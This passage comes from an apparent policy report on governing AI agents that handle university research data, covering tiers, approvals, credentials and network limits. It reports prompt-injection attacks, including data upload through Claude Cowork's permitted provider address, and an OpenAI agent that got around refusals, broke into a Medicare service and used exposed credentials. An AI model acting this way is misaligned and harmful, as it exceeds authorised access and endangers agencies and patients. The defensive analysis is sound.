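- No session may combine private data (Tier 2 or above), untrusted text and outside communication, unless a person approves each outgoing message. This exception applies only to Tier 2.
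- A session with Tier 3 or 4 data has no outside communication beyond an approved model provider and, for Tier 3, exports that a person has approved. If the session has also read untrusted text, the person checks and sends the file herself.
- An agent that reads untrusted text may not change the only copy of anything.

A hosted model complicates the limit because the session must stay connected to the provider. Willison reported in January that attackers could misuse such a connection. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own service. Security researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to that service with an attacker's account key, so the attacker could retrieve them. A local model with no outside connection avoids this problem.

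Test results do not yet show that better models will soon make the limit unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its recent models in automatic mode. Willison wants independent confirmation, and doubts that any such mode could stop an attack hidden inside a software package that the agent has a good reason to run. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because repeated attempts at the same 72 scenarios are not independent.

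Earlier defences also looked strong until they were tested harder. Willison summarises a 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero. The newer results are encouraging, but a university can still keep the limit for data it cannot get back.

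### Five requests from the laboratory

The table applies the rule to five requests. It assumes that each agent runs under an account that opens only the dataset it needs.

| Request | Outside rule | Oversight level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the public mouse data | None | Review afterwards | Yes |
| Rewrite the only copy of the cell recordings | None | None is enough, because nobody can replace the original | No, but the agent may work on a copy |
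| Analyse the patient records | The hospital's agreement | Approval at set points | Yes, if the agreement permits it, with a local model and no web access |
| Send the genomes to a hosted model | NIH's terms | Not relevant without permission | No, unless NIH approves the provider in writing |
| Let an agent start other agents | Depends on the data | Approval of each new agent's instructions | Yes for Tiers 1 to 3, no for Tier 4 |

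**Plotting the public data.** The agent can read the mouse data, run code and save an image at the lowest oversight level. Teachers College's *Secure AI In Research* generally accepts even consumer AI tools for published datasets, but tells researchers to verify the output. The researcher should check which measurements the agent left out before she puts the plot in a paper. If she wants the agent to email the plot to a co-author, she has to approve the message.

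**Rewriting the only copy of the measurements.** The Tier 2 column would allow the agent to write with review afterwards, but a review can't restore overwritten readings. The label for irreplaceable data overrides the table and makes the original read-only. The researcher gives the agent a copy and has it save each correction as a new version. Panta and colleagues describe a similar approach in the GlueX calibration database, where a new calibration never replaces an earlier one and users can recover any past state. If the group later uses the cleaned version for its paper, it can still check it against the raw readings.

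**Analysing the patient records.** If the laboratory has to ask the hospital first, the agent may not analyse the records until the hospital agrees. If the agreement already permits a local model for this task, the researcher approves a plan that names the file and the analysis, then checks the script before it runs on all 8,000 records. The agent has no web access, so she downloads the list of drug codes for it beforehand. Because that list is untrusted text, the agent only saves its table of results in a folder. A reviewer checks the table for small groups before anyone sends it out.

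A request to send the genomes to a hosted model fails at the first step, before the permission table applies, unless NIH has approved the provider in writing. Even with that approval, the researcher would still have to approve each action. Until NIH approves the provider, a local model on a compliant system can do the work.

**Letting an agent start other agents.** If an agent divides a literature search on the mouse genes among five others, the researcher approves each one's instructions, including its files, tools and stopping point. None of the five may have more access than the agent that started it. Each also needs its own approval, since SMU warns that approving a platform does not approve every agent that works with it.

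The limit on combinations has to cover the whole group of agents. If one agent reads patient records, another browses the web and the two exchange messages, they can leak data just as a single agent with both kinds of access could. Splitting the work between them prevents this only if someone also blocks the messages. Every agent in a group that handles patient records must therefore run locally and without web access.

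Agents may not pass genome work to other agents, for practical reasons. Five agents taking 60 actions each would leave the researcher with 300 actions to approve, and each agent could leave a transcript that she would have to find and delete when the project closes. Using several agents also makes it harder to trace which one did what. Stanford lists identity between agents as an open issue and suggests that each agent log which agent called it.

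### Are tables too coarse?

A table with 24 entries for data and actions will treat different cases the same way. In Tier 3, exporting a count of patients on a common drug needs the same oversight as exporting a list of people with a rare disease. In Tier 4, an agent may not send a co-author the number of genomes in the dataset, even though that number reveals nothing about any individual. A reviewer who looked at each case could distinguish between them.

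That judgement takes time. Suppose a university receives 400 requests a year and a full review of each takes two hours, or 800 hours. If staff can use a table to settle 340 of them in five minutes each and fully review the other 60, the total falls to about 148 hours. If they could settle only half that way, it would be about 417 hours. These figures are illustrative, but the saving is large because most requests probably resemble earlier ones. Stanford similarly says it lets staff certify lower-risk systems themselves to avoid a bottleneck that would slow deployment.

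Case-by-case review could also be less safe, because researchers who wait weeks for permission to plot public data may stop asking. Letting each researcher decide would avoid the wait, but Wharton considers it unreasonable to expect typical users, even trained ones, to work out the right controls across several systems.

The two approaches can also be combined, with a table settling the routine parts of a request and a person judging the exports and deletions. The reviewer of a Tier 3 export still looks at the particular file, and can approve the drug count but reject the list of rare diagnoses.

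Some requests will still not fit the table well. The University of Guelph intends to extend its list of permitted and unauthorised uses as new ones arise. A university could keep a similar list, reviewing an unusual request once, recording the decision and applying it to later requests of the same kind. Exceptions could relax the table's minimums, but not outside rules. For Tier 4, a sensible early entry would allow a person to send out simple totals that the agent had prepared.

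A quick answer must also expire when the facts behind it change. Stanford requires staff to reclassify a system when it gains access to new data or tools, gets a wider audience, switches to a different underlying model, is put to a new use or is involved in an incident. If the laboratory adds an email connector to the agent that plots mouse data, the earlier approval no longer covers what the agent can do.

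## Who decides, and how a request is handled

The permission table gives the right answer only if the facts about the request are correct. Someone has to confirm that the hospital's agreement allows the task, that the agent's account can open only one folder, and that the researcher has put the data in the correct tier. No single office at a university can confirm all three.

### What each party can authorise

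The table shows a typical division of authority. It is a synthesis of published policies and ordinary university practice, and job titles vary.

| Party | What it can authorise | What it is badly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | The task, the group's own data and the choice of reviewer | Whether a contract lets an outside company receive data |
| Data steward | Which fields an agent may use, and for what purpose | Whether software will keep the agent within those limits |
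| Information security office | The tool, the account and the machine | Whether a table of results could identify a patient |
| Ethics board | Changes to an approved study, within what participants agreed to | Whether a product is secure |
| Contracts office | The university's agreements with data holders and AI providers | Whether the analysis needs the data |
| Outside data holder | Uses of its data that the agreement does not already cover | How the laboratory has set up its accounts |
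| Senior management | University-wide rules and exceptions to them | The details of one request |

One party's approval can't replace another's. If the security office approves a hosted model for confidential data, it has found that the provider protects data well enough, but it has not asked the hospital whether its patient records can be used with the model. A researcher who sees "approved for confidential data" on a list of tools could easily mistake it for permission to use those records.

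The principal investigator knows the data best but has a stake in the result and usually cannot sign contracts for the university. Even clicking "accept" on a free AI tool can create a contract. The Research Foundation for SUNY, which administers grants for the State University of New York, requires its central office staff to obtain every new AI tool, even a free one, through its procurement process.

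Many research datasets have no data steward. Universities mostly created the role for administrative records such as payroll and grades, so there may be nobody outside the heart laboratory who is responsible for its cell recordings. The principal investigator can act as steward for Tier 2 data. For Tiers 3 and 4, the dean or the research office should name a steward who is not on the project.

### How universities divide the decision

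Some universities give the decision to whoever is responsible for the data. The University at Buffalo's *Data Access Policy* (2013, updated in 2024) gives control over access to data trustees, senior leaders such as deans and vice presidents, who may delegate it to data stewards. The steward identifies a person's duties and grants access only to the parts of the data those duties require. Buffalo reviews access every six months, and nobody may transfer their access.

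These rules were written for people, but they suit agents well. If the steward judges need by the agent's task instead of the person's duties, an agent that counts patients by drug needs only the drug column. The policy also bars users from reproducing data outside the approved systems, and an agent would break that rule by saving a transcript containing patient rows on a laptop.

A separate University at Buffalo (2010) policy, last revised in 2018, requires a data trustee's approval to access, collect, store or transmit university data. A November 2025 draft would require the trustee's explicit approval to use AI with university data, but Buffalo does not appear to have adopted it.

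The draft would matter most for local models. An agent that uses a hosted model transmits data to the provider, so the 2018 wording already seems to require a trustee's approval. A local agent transmits nothing to an outside company, so a researcher who already has access to the data could argue that she needs no new approval to run one. The draft would remove that argument. Buffalo's rules may also change because of a systemwide policy. *SUNY sets systemwide AI policy* (University at Buffalo, 2026) reports that the State University of New York, Buffalo's parent system, set an AI policy for all its campuses this year.

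Other universities begin by reviewing the tool. Binghamton University, in the same state system, requires its Information Security office to approve any generative AI tool before staff use it with protected information, including for research. The office must have a documented risk review. The office is well placed to assess a provider's security, but it would need help to decide whether a drug count fits the purpose stated in a hospital's agreement.

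Committees can bring these kinds of knowledge together. Northeastern University's *New AI Policy* sends certain uses of AI to a review committee. At Syracuse University, vendors need written consent from the Data Governance Committee before they train models on university data. Whitfield reports in *ECU gears up for ongoing AI policing* that East Carolina University divides oversight of AI among its data governance committee, its IT security staff and committees of the Faculty Senate. When several bodies share oversight, a researcher needs to know which one will decide a request.

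The president of the University of Nebraska set rules for AI use in an executive memorandum in November 2026. *University of Nebraska sets new rules for artificial intelligence use across campuses* (Dunker, 2026) quotes him as wanting "university-wide expectations" for secure and responsible use. *NU sets expectations on AI use for faculty, staff* (Peal) reports that the memorandum bans the use of institutional and research data in personal AI subscriptions, tools that claim ownership rights, and technologies that use the data to train other models.

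A ban like this needs no decision-maker, so no one has to wait for a decision. It is also broad enough that, as Peal describes it, a researcher could not use her own subscription even on recordings she was about to publish. But it doesn't specify who approves an agent that runs under a university contract. An earlier statement by the University of Nebraska allowed staff to enter institutional data into a generative AI tool if the data were low risk, or if the tool had passed internal review and the central IT office had published guidance on it. Under that rule, too, the university approves the tool rather than the task.

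Wagner's working guidelines for law faculty at the University of Pennsylvania separate advice from formal authority, which stays with the responsible university offices. Any department that writes its own guide would find this distinction useful. An experienced colleague can explain how to confine an agent to one folder, but a researcher can't cite that advice as the university's permission.

Outside agreements complicate all of these arrangements. The first draft of the University of Colorado's system-wide AI policy gives ultimate authority to the president and chancellors. However, a chancellor can't relax a hospital's terms, only tighten them. The second draft acknowledges that separate agreements may govern AI in research and should be harmonised with the policy.

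### A request that nobody answered

A researcher can follow a university's procedure and still get no decision. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) studied the gap between receiving access to an AI system and having the university's permission to use it.

Her study has two parts. In September 2026 she collected the public terms of 15 programmes that give academics AI accounts, credits or computing time. She excluded two because their pages did not mention AI and three because their deadlines had passed. The remaining ten were then coded in two separate AI-assisted passes, using the same written rules.

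| What the public terms contained | Programmes, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| At least one explicit condition for applying | 9 |
| No stated length of access | 6 |
| No measure of use or results | 7 |
| No statement of who is liable | 5 or 7, depending on the coding pass |
| No clear path from award to use without further action by the university | 8 or 9, depending on the coding pass |

Lavinda had expected to find many hidden conditions that only a university could meet, but each pass found three in total, so her hypothesis failed. The programmes described who could apply much better than what happened after an award. The last row of the table is the least certain, because it includes unclear cases and the two passes classified only five of the ten programmes the same way.

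In the second part she followed her own request at one US university. She had been awarded a workspace with 25 seats for her research team. In its policy, the university told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, and promised that its vendor management staff would route the request. She asked whether supervised student researchers could use the workspace with public or other non-restricted information, and what approval they would need. An automated system created a ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had sent a substantive reply, asked for documents or named a person who would decide. The university still had not replied when she published the study.

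This is one case at one university, and the author was also the applicant. The date of the request comes from her own account, and outsiders can't check the documents, which she withheld to avoid identifying the university. The case doesn't show why nobody answered or how often this happens. Eighteen days is a short wait, and an office that normally takes a month to reply would not have answered by then either.

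The request excluded confidential and restricted data, so much of the work would have fallen in Tier 1. With a published table, she could have had an answer for that part on the day she asked. The delay also matters more than it seems to, because an award may already be running. If the award lasts 365 days, as awards with a stated length generally do in her sample, the 18-day delay takes up about 5 per cent of it.

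Lavinda recommends that universities publish where to send a request, who decides, what evidence they need, which data they allow, how long an answer takes and how to appeal. She cites the University of Maryland, which documents several ways to obtain Claude and says where central support is unavailable.

### Rules that give no clear answer

Written rules sometimes don't settle a case. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) tested the public policies of 20 Australian universities against 15 invented cases. All 15 concern students using AI in assessed work, not research data, so the study can't show how often data rules fail, but it does show how a rule can leave its reader without an answer.

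Of the 300 combinations of case and university, 56 (18.7 per cent) were indeterminate, meaning the university's documents were insufficient or contradictory. A student who used AI to find sources and then checked them independently got no clear answer at 16 of the 20 universities. When the assessment instructions explicitly banned AI, all 20 universities gave the same answer.

Curtin University and RMIT University show why defaults matter. Neither university's binding rules for these cases mentioned generative AI. Curtin's guidance had a short default that required written permission, and only 1 of its 15 cases was indeterminate. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course requirements but did not specify what applied if those didn't address the issue, and 10 of its 15 cases were indeterminate.

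The exact counts are uncertain. Poudyal coded the cases with help from Claude Code, and an independent coder who recoded 75 of them without AI agreed on 43. Ten of the 32 disagreements were about whether a case was indeterminate or permitted with conditions. The contrast between Curtin and RMIT is more persuasive than the overall percentage, because the missing default is visible in the text.

Rules about data can also support conflicting answers. The University at Buffalo's guidance on generative AI (2024) tells staff not to enter protected data, including non-public research data, into tools that the university has no contract for. This suggests that they may enter it into contracted tools. But the guidance also makes users responsible for keeping protected data out of their prompts, with no exception for contracted tools. A researcher could therefore read it as either allowing or forbidding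 the use of a contracted tool on unpublished recordings.

Poudyal suggests extending the method to research integrity and proprietary data. A university could do this with little effort before publishing a policy on agents. It could give the heart laboratory's five requests to ten researchers, ask each to find the answers in the draft, and rewrite any rule they disagree on.

### One request, from form to decision

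The procedure below is a proposal that draws on these rules and studies, and no university has adopted it. It follows one request from the heart laboratory, whose postdoctoral researcher wants an agent to count how many of the hospital's patients take each drug.

She submits one form to one office on Monday 1 March 2027. A coordinator there sends it to everyone who has to sign.

| The form must state | Her first version |
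|---|---|
| Task | Count patients by drug and save one table |
| Data and tier | De-identified patient records, all fields, Tier 3 |
| Outside rules | The hospital's data use agreement, attached |
| Agent and model | Named program, local model, university server |
| Access | A new account that opens one folder, with no web access |
| Actions | Read, compute and write new files |
| Oversight | She approves the plan and the script, and a named colleague checks any export |
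| By-products | Transcript and notes stay on the server until she deletes them at the end |
| End date | 31 December 2027 |

The data steward applies Buffalo's test and returns the form on Wednesday, because a drug count does not need birth years, postal areas or diagnoses. The researcher narrows the request to the drug column. The file stays in Tier 3, but a misbehaving agent would now have far less data to disclose.

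The security office tests the new account on 9 March and confirms that it can't open the genomes. On 11 March the contracts office confirms that the agreement, which ends on 30 June, allows a local model for this purpose. The principal investigator confirms that the analysis belongs to the project and that the colleague who checks exports does not depend on the result. The ethics board has nothing to decide, because the task stays within the approved study. The coordinator issues the approval on 12 March, with an end date of 30 June.

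A request for data in another tier would need different signatures.

| Tier | Who signs | Answer due within | Longest approval | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Public | The researcher, who records the use | No wait | 12 months | No answer is needed |
| 2 Internal | The principal investigator, with a copy to the security office, which may object | 5 working days | 12 months | The agent may start |
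| 3 Confidential | Principal investigator, data steward, security office and, if an agreement applies, contracts office | 10 working days | 6 months | The answer is no for now, and a named senior official must decide within 5 more working days |
| 4 Restricted | The same people, once the data holder has given any permission that its terms require | 20 working days | 6 months | As for Tier 3 |

The ethics board joins the decision at any tier if a task departs from the approved study or from what participants agreed to. Senior management signs off only on exceptions to the university's own rules.

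The people who sign a request should review it in parallel, because if four of them took five working days each in turn, it would take four weeks. Even in parallel, if each of the four meets the deadline in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four will meet it in only about 66 per cent. About a third of requests would be late, so the coordinator has to chase replies.

Poudyal describes systems that treat silence as a refusal until a named authority grants permission. This is the safer default for patient records, but the delay falls entirely on the researcher, not on the office that hasn't answered. Passing an unanswered request to a named official puts some of the pressure back on the university. In Tier 2, an unanswered request can count as approved, because the principal investigator has already agreed and the table allows only local models or ones under a university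 contract. Silence from an outside data holder never counts as permission.

An approval should expire at the earliest of the tier's limit, the end of the project and the end of the data agreement. The six-month limit is based on Buffalo's review of access. It adds paperwork for long projects, so renewal should be short. The researcher confirms that nothing has changed, and the people who signed the approval have five working days to object. If the researcher does not renew, the agent loses its access.

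**Changes that reopen the decision.** An approval should be reopened for the same reasons Stanford reclassifies a system, such as new data or a different model. It should also be reopened if the reviewer changes, the hospital's agreement is amended or, for a hosted model, the provider has new terms on how long it keeps data. A routine software update should not reopen an approval unless it adds a tool or a connection, since a program that updates every week would otherwise need approval every week.

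### Central approval or the research group?

The argument for letting groups decide starts from their knowledge of their own data. A cardiologist can tell which diagnoses are rare enough to identify someone, while a central officer who handles requests from every faculty probably can't. Colorado State University leaves rules on AI in the classroom to its departments, and Paul DiRado, a philosopher there, welcomes this because departments differ so much, according to The Rocky Mountain Collegian's *CSU faculty members discuss role of AI policy across departments* (2026). His point concerns teaching, but research data vary at least as much.

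Groups also handle requests faster, and researchers who face long waits may stop asking. As in Lavinda's case, a central rule can require approval without providing a way to get it.

The main argument for central approval is that one group's mistake can harm many people outside the group. NIH can suspend a whole university's access to controlled genomes if the university stops complying. If 40 groups of equal size use such data and one causes a suspension, that group suffers only 2.5 per cent of the lost access, and the other 39 suffer the rest. Patients whose records leak also have no say in the laboratory's decisions. A group that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take more risk than the university should accept.

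A central office also sees risks that no single group can see, such as two laboratories each holding half of a dataset that would identify people if the halves were joined. It can also negotiate one contract with an AI provider instead of leaving every group to accept standard terms.

Public university systems often combine the two approaches. The Montana University System sets minimum expectations, including for research, that its institutions can adapt. *University of Alaska regents consider draft AI policy* (Diep, 2026) describes a proposal that would require each of the university's three campuses to have its own AI plan.

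For research data, who decides can depend on who a mistake would harm. In Tiers 1 and 2, a mistake mostly harms the research group, which may lose its own recordings or publish a wrong figure, so the group should decide. In Tiers 3 and 4, the harm falls largely on patients, data holders and other laboratories, so people outside the group should sign as well. The principal investigator has to sign at every tier above the first, so the group still contributes its knowledge.

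Under this division, a group can avoid central review by putting its data in a lower tier. The data steward can discourage this with spot checks. If 10 per cent of the entries in Tiers 1 and 2 are wrongly classified, a random check of 30 entries has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Finding one would show the university that it has a problem, though the check would not catch every mistake.

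### Who answers for harm by an approved agent

Vermont and Wharton hold the person who authorises or uses an agent responsible, so approval does not transfer responsibility to the agent. The company that supplies the agent will often try to disclaim responsibility. Lavinda cites Christoph Treude's study of the terms of AI coding tools, which found that the terms repeatedly pass responsibility for correctness, safety and legal compliance to the developers who use the tools.

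The university is responsible to the hospital or NIH for the breach, and under NIH's terms the principal investigator is too. Neither can use an internal approval form as a defence, because the data holder never agreed to be bound by it.

Within the university, each person should be responsible for what they confirmed. Otherwise, when four people sign a form, each can assume that someone else checked. The table shows how this applies to the drug count.

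| What went wrong | Who answers for it inside the university |
|---|---|
| The researcher turned on web search after the approval | The researcher |
| The account could open the genomes, although the form ruled this out | The security office |
| The agreement barred the task, although the contracts office had confirmed that it was allowed | The contracts office |
| The reviewer sent out a table that identified a patient | The reviewer, and the principal investigator if the reviewer had no time to check it |
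| Everyone kept to the approval, and the agent still overwrote another file in its folder | The principal investigator |

In the last row, the principal investigator has to answer for the result even though she did nothing wrong. She chose to use an agent for the task, so she has to report the damage, repair what she can and explain what happened. Disciplining her would make sense only if she had ignored a limit or a warning.

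The same distinction should protect reviewers. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a planted dangerous command, so a reviewer who misses one bad action among hundreds has made an ordinary mistake. If the laboratory gave that person 300 approvals a day, whoever designed the work is largely at fault.

Heavy penalties can also delay the reports that limit damage. The University at Buffalo's *Standards for Protecting University Data* require people who suspect misuse to tell the data trustee or the security office, and allow penalties up to dismissal for breaking the university's rules on restricted data. NIH wants to be notified within 24 hours after an incident is discovered. A postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract who finds genome data in the wrong folder may be tempted to delete it and say nothing. A university that wants to hear about such incidents quickly should promise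 in its policy not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly.

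## Enforcing the limits in accounts and software

The approval of 12 March lets the postdoctoral researcher's agent use one column of the hospital's file to count patients by drug until 30 June. So far these limits exist only in a document, and the agent will stay within them only if the university's systems block every request that exceeds them.

### A separate identity and a short-lived credential

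The agent first needs its own identity, an entry in the university's account system that records the person it acts for. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, with a link to whoever operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also treats agents as identities in their own right. A separate identity lets the data server distinguish the researcher from her agent and give the agent less access.

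When she starts a session, the university's login service checks that the approval is still in force and gives the agent a credential, a digital pass to present with each request. The table shows what this credential could contain for the patient records. It is an illustration based on the approved form, not a published template.

| Field | Content for the drug count | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Heart laboratory agent 3, on a named university server | Separates the agent's requests from the researcher's |
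| Acting for | The postdoctoral researcher | Shows who answers for the session |
| Approval | The number of the 12 March approval | Lets the server check that the approval still holds |
| Task | Count patients by drug | Lets a reviewer compare the log with the approved task |
| Data | A copy of the patient file with only the drug column | Keeps birth years, postal areas and diagnoses out of reach |
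| Actions | Read, compute, write new files to one folder | Rules out exporting, deleting and starting other agents |
| Where it works | The laboratory's data server | Makes the credential useless on other systems |
| When it works | 15 March 2027, 09:00 to 10:00 | Shortens the life of a stolen copy |
| Matching key | A secret key that stays on the agent's server | Makes a stolen copy useless without the key |

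Ordinary folder permissions can't restrict an agent to one column of a file. The data steward's decision to allow only drug data therefore takes effect when someone copies only that data into a separate file.

The task has no such limit, so when the researcher approves the script, she has to check that the count serves the approved study.

Many agents instead use an API key, a fixed password for a program. According to NIST's post, anyone who obtains such a key can use it, it usually gives broad access, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The approval lasts 110 days, so a thief who took a fixed key on the first day could use it for all 110. A one-hour credential would work for an hour at most, and only if the thief also had the matching key.

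Short-lived credentials don't help if an attacker takes control of the agent through a hidden instruction, because the agent then uses a valid credential on the attacker's behalf. The remaining limits must work even when the agent is compromised.

### Checking each request

The data server checks every request against the agent's credential and refuses anything the credential doesn't cover, such as a request for the original patient file. A single check at login would miss such a request, because the agent chooses which files to open as it works.

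Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf, traditionally grants broad permissions such as "read files". An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much more specific ones. NIST's post also describes Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would help narrow an agent's authority each time it hands work to another agent.

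Write access needs an additional check, because an agent can damage a file it has permission to change. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, present a prototype from their data company, Bauplan Labs. An agent repairs a failed chain of data-processing scripts on a branch (a separate version of the tables). The new version replaces the main one only if it passes a test the data's owner wrote beforehand. Some models failed to make the repair, but the main tables were unharmed.

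The heart laboratory could use this method for cleaned versions of its cell recordings. Before a new version replaced the last one, a test would check that none of the 12,000 readings had disappeared without a recorded reason.

The prototype is weaker evidence on confidentiality. Its scripts had no internet access, but the agent could query tables and used models hosted by outside providers, so query results could still reach those providers. The company also tested only one staged fault in its own product and describes the work as a demonstration of feasibility.

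### Restricting the network

The credential limits what the agent can open, and network rules limit where it can send what it has read. The safest rule blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list. For the drug count, the list would include only the data server and the university machine that runs the model.

A list of forbidden addresses is a much weaker limit than a list of permitted ones. An agent may still reach a blocked site through an unblocked service that fetches pages from other sites. With a list of permitted addresses, the security office has to consider this risk only for the few services on it.

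### Logs and revocation

The data server and the network should write the log to a machine the agent can't reach. Each entry gives the time, the agent, the researcher, the approval number, the file, the action and whether the server allowed it. The log should record file and column names but no patient rows, which would make it another copy of Tier 3 data.

Monthly log reviews help an investigation but don't stop anything, so the software should also alert the security office to refused requests, attempts to reach unlisted addresses and unusually large reads. The drug count needs one small file, so 50 refused requests in an hour would be a good reason to halt the session automatically.

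If the server looks up the approval at each request, revoking it ends the agent's access at the next request. If the server reads only the expiry time in the credential, the agent could continue for up to an hour after revocation. For patient records, the lookup is worth the slight delay. After 30 June the login service stops issuing credentials, so nobody has to remember to close the account.

Revocation works only if the agent has no other way in.

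### Why the researcher's own account defeats the scheme

If the agent runs under the researcher's own account, the data server treats the agent's requests as hers. She may open all four datasets, so the server allows the agent to open the genomes as well as the drug column. The log records her name beside every action, so nobody can tell later which files she opened and which the agent opened. To revoke the agent's access, the security office would also have to revoke hers.

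Even an agent with its own identity can get around its limits if it runs inside the researcher's login on her laptop, because it could find one of her saved passwords and use that instead of its own credential. NIST's post warns that even a strictly limited agent may use forgotten credentials to gain more access. It suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, a closed-off environment on the machine. For work with the patient records, the container should hold none of the researcher's own credentials.

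The main argument for a personal account is convenience. In its post, NIST acknowledges that many developers prefer to work locally and expects local agents to persist. A small department also can't build its own login service for agents. For Tiers 1 and 2, a second ordinary account that opens one folder would provide much of the benefit, since it limits access and keeps the agent's actions separate in the log. For Tiers 3 and 4, the university should supply the complete arrangement centrally, so that a laboratory can request it instead of building it.

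### Why filtering for prompt injection is not enough

A prompt injection filter checks incoming text for hidden instructions and must recognise them however they are worded. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, and an attacker plants 100 different versions on pages the agent reads. If the filter's mistakes are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one version gets through. A determined attacker can do better by testing new wording against the filter. Researchers defeated most of 12 published defences this way.

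A network rule compares the destination with a list and refuses the connection if the destination is not there. It doesn't interpret the text, so a persuasive instruction can't change the result. During the drug count, an attacker who controlled the agent could make it read the drug column but not send the column to an outside address. The limit on combining private data, untrusted text and outside communication works for the same reason. Restricted access also reduces the loss if the network rule fails.

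An approved connection can still leak data, as in the attack on Claude Cowork, so each service on the list should accept only the laboratory's credentials.

Limits on an agent's access and network traffic protect the data better than they protect the accuracy of the results. For example, a hidden instruction could make the agent leave one drug out of a count, and the resulting table would look normal. Filters are worth using because they stop some of these attacks, but someone still has to check the table against the records.

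### What NIST has asked and published

Universities can't yet copy an official design for these controls. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper on how existing identity standards might apply to agents. The paper's questions fall into six groups.

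| Group | What NIST asks | How it arises in the heart laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| General | What do organisations use agents for, and which risks worry them? | Cleaning readings carries different risks from counting patients |
| Identification | Should an agent's identity be permanent or end with the task? | One identity could serve all four datasets, or each approval could create a new one |
| Authentication | What is strong proof of an agent's identity, and how should keys be issued and withdrawn? | Someone must issue and withdraw the agent's secret key |
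| Authorisation | How can least privilege work if nobody can fully predict what the agent will need? | A script may fail without a file that the approval left out |
| Auditing | How can logs resist tampering and link actions to a person's authorisation? | The hospital may ask who authorised a particular read |
| Prompt injection | What prevents it, and what limits the damage afterwards? | A downloaded list of drug codes may contain an instruction |

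The authorisation group also asks how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. For example, a credential could permit access to each of the three patient files, even though joining them singles people out. Until there is a standard answer, the data steward has to identify such combinations before approving a request.

The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session description, reports more than 600 formal responses. One comment, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarises, called for a cryptographic link between an agent and the person who gave it authority.

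NIST has since published its post on identity and a summary of the comments. As of 17 November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI), still had a request for comments but no project description or practice guide.

Another part of NIST requested information on the wider security of agents in January (NIST, 2026), and the law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST planned listening sessions for finance, health care and education. Universities may raise their concerns at the education session, but the concept paper's three suggested uses are office work, security and software development. The paper also postpones work on external agents from untrusted sources, which could leave laboratories without guidance on handling a collaborator's agent.

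NIST's post says that organisations can already issue narrowly limited credentials that work only on a named system, so a university doesn't have to wait for the practice guide.

### Policies that nobody enforces

Many organisations appear to have written policies without building the controls to enforce them. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Delinea, in which 99.7 per cent of IT and security leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents may access.

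| What the leaders said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It has a formal policy on AI access to data | 99.7% |
| It checks AI access against the policy in real time | About 51% |
| It has a way to end AI access automatically when a session ends | 58% |
| It can detect in real time when an agent goes outside its intended scope | 19% |

In addition, 42 per cent said many agent credentials remain active until an audit. Under such a system, the drug-count agent could keep access to the patient records for months after the hospital's agreement ended.

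Delinea sells software that controls and records agents' access, so it benefits if customers believe there is a gap. The survey covered 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations with at least 500 employees that were already using or piloting AI. The shares are a poor estimate for any particular university, since the survey was not of universities and recorded what leaders believed about their systems without testing them. The gap is still plausible, because a committee can write a policy in a month, while real-time checks require changes to every system that holds data.

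Delinea also found that 87 per cent had experienced or suspected an incident in the past year in which AI accessed sensitive information that its task didn't require. The figure includes suspected incidents, so it doesn't measure the rate of breaches.

A university can use a simple test to check how well its systems enforce an agent's limits. The security office places a harmless file outside the agent's permitted folder, tells the agent to open it, and records whether the server blocks the attempt and how long the alert takes to arrive.

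### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent was refused some of the information and got around the restrictions.

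The agent broke into a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and admits that its models accessed government websites without authorisation.

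OpenAI's review also found activity at other agencies. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system, which is a risk with any key that works for whoever holds it. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they obtained apparently public statistics through outside browsing and download services, and tried but failed to bypass access controls.

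OpenAI has not published the full instructions, so it is unclear whether the agent disobeyed an explicit ban. The case does show that an agent asked for public information may not use only that. The access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare held without depending on the agent's cooperation.

The breach is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary research. The model was not intended for release and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The company found the case in a review of billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament. But the task was an ordinary one that a health economist could easily give an agent.

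### Nineteen actions in a security test

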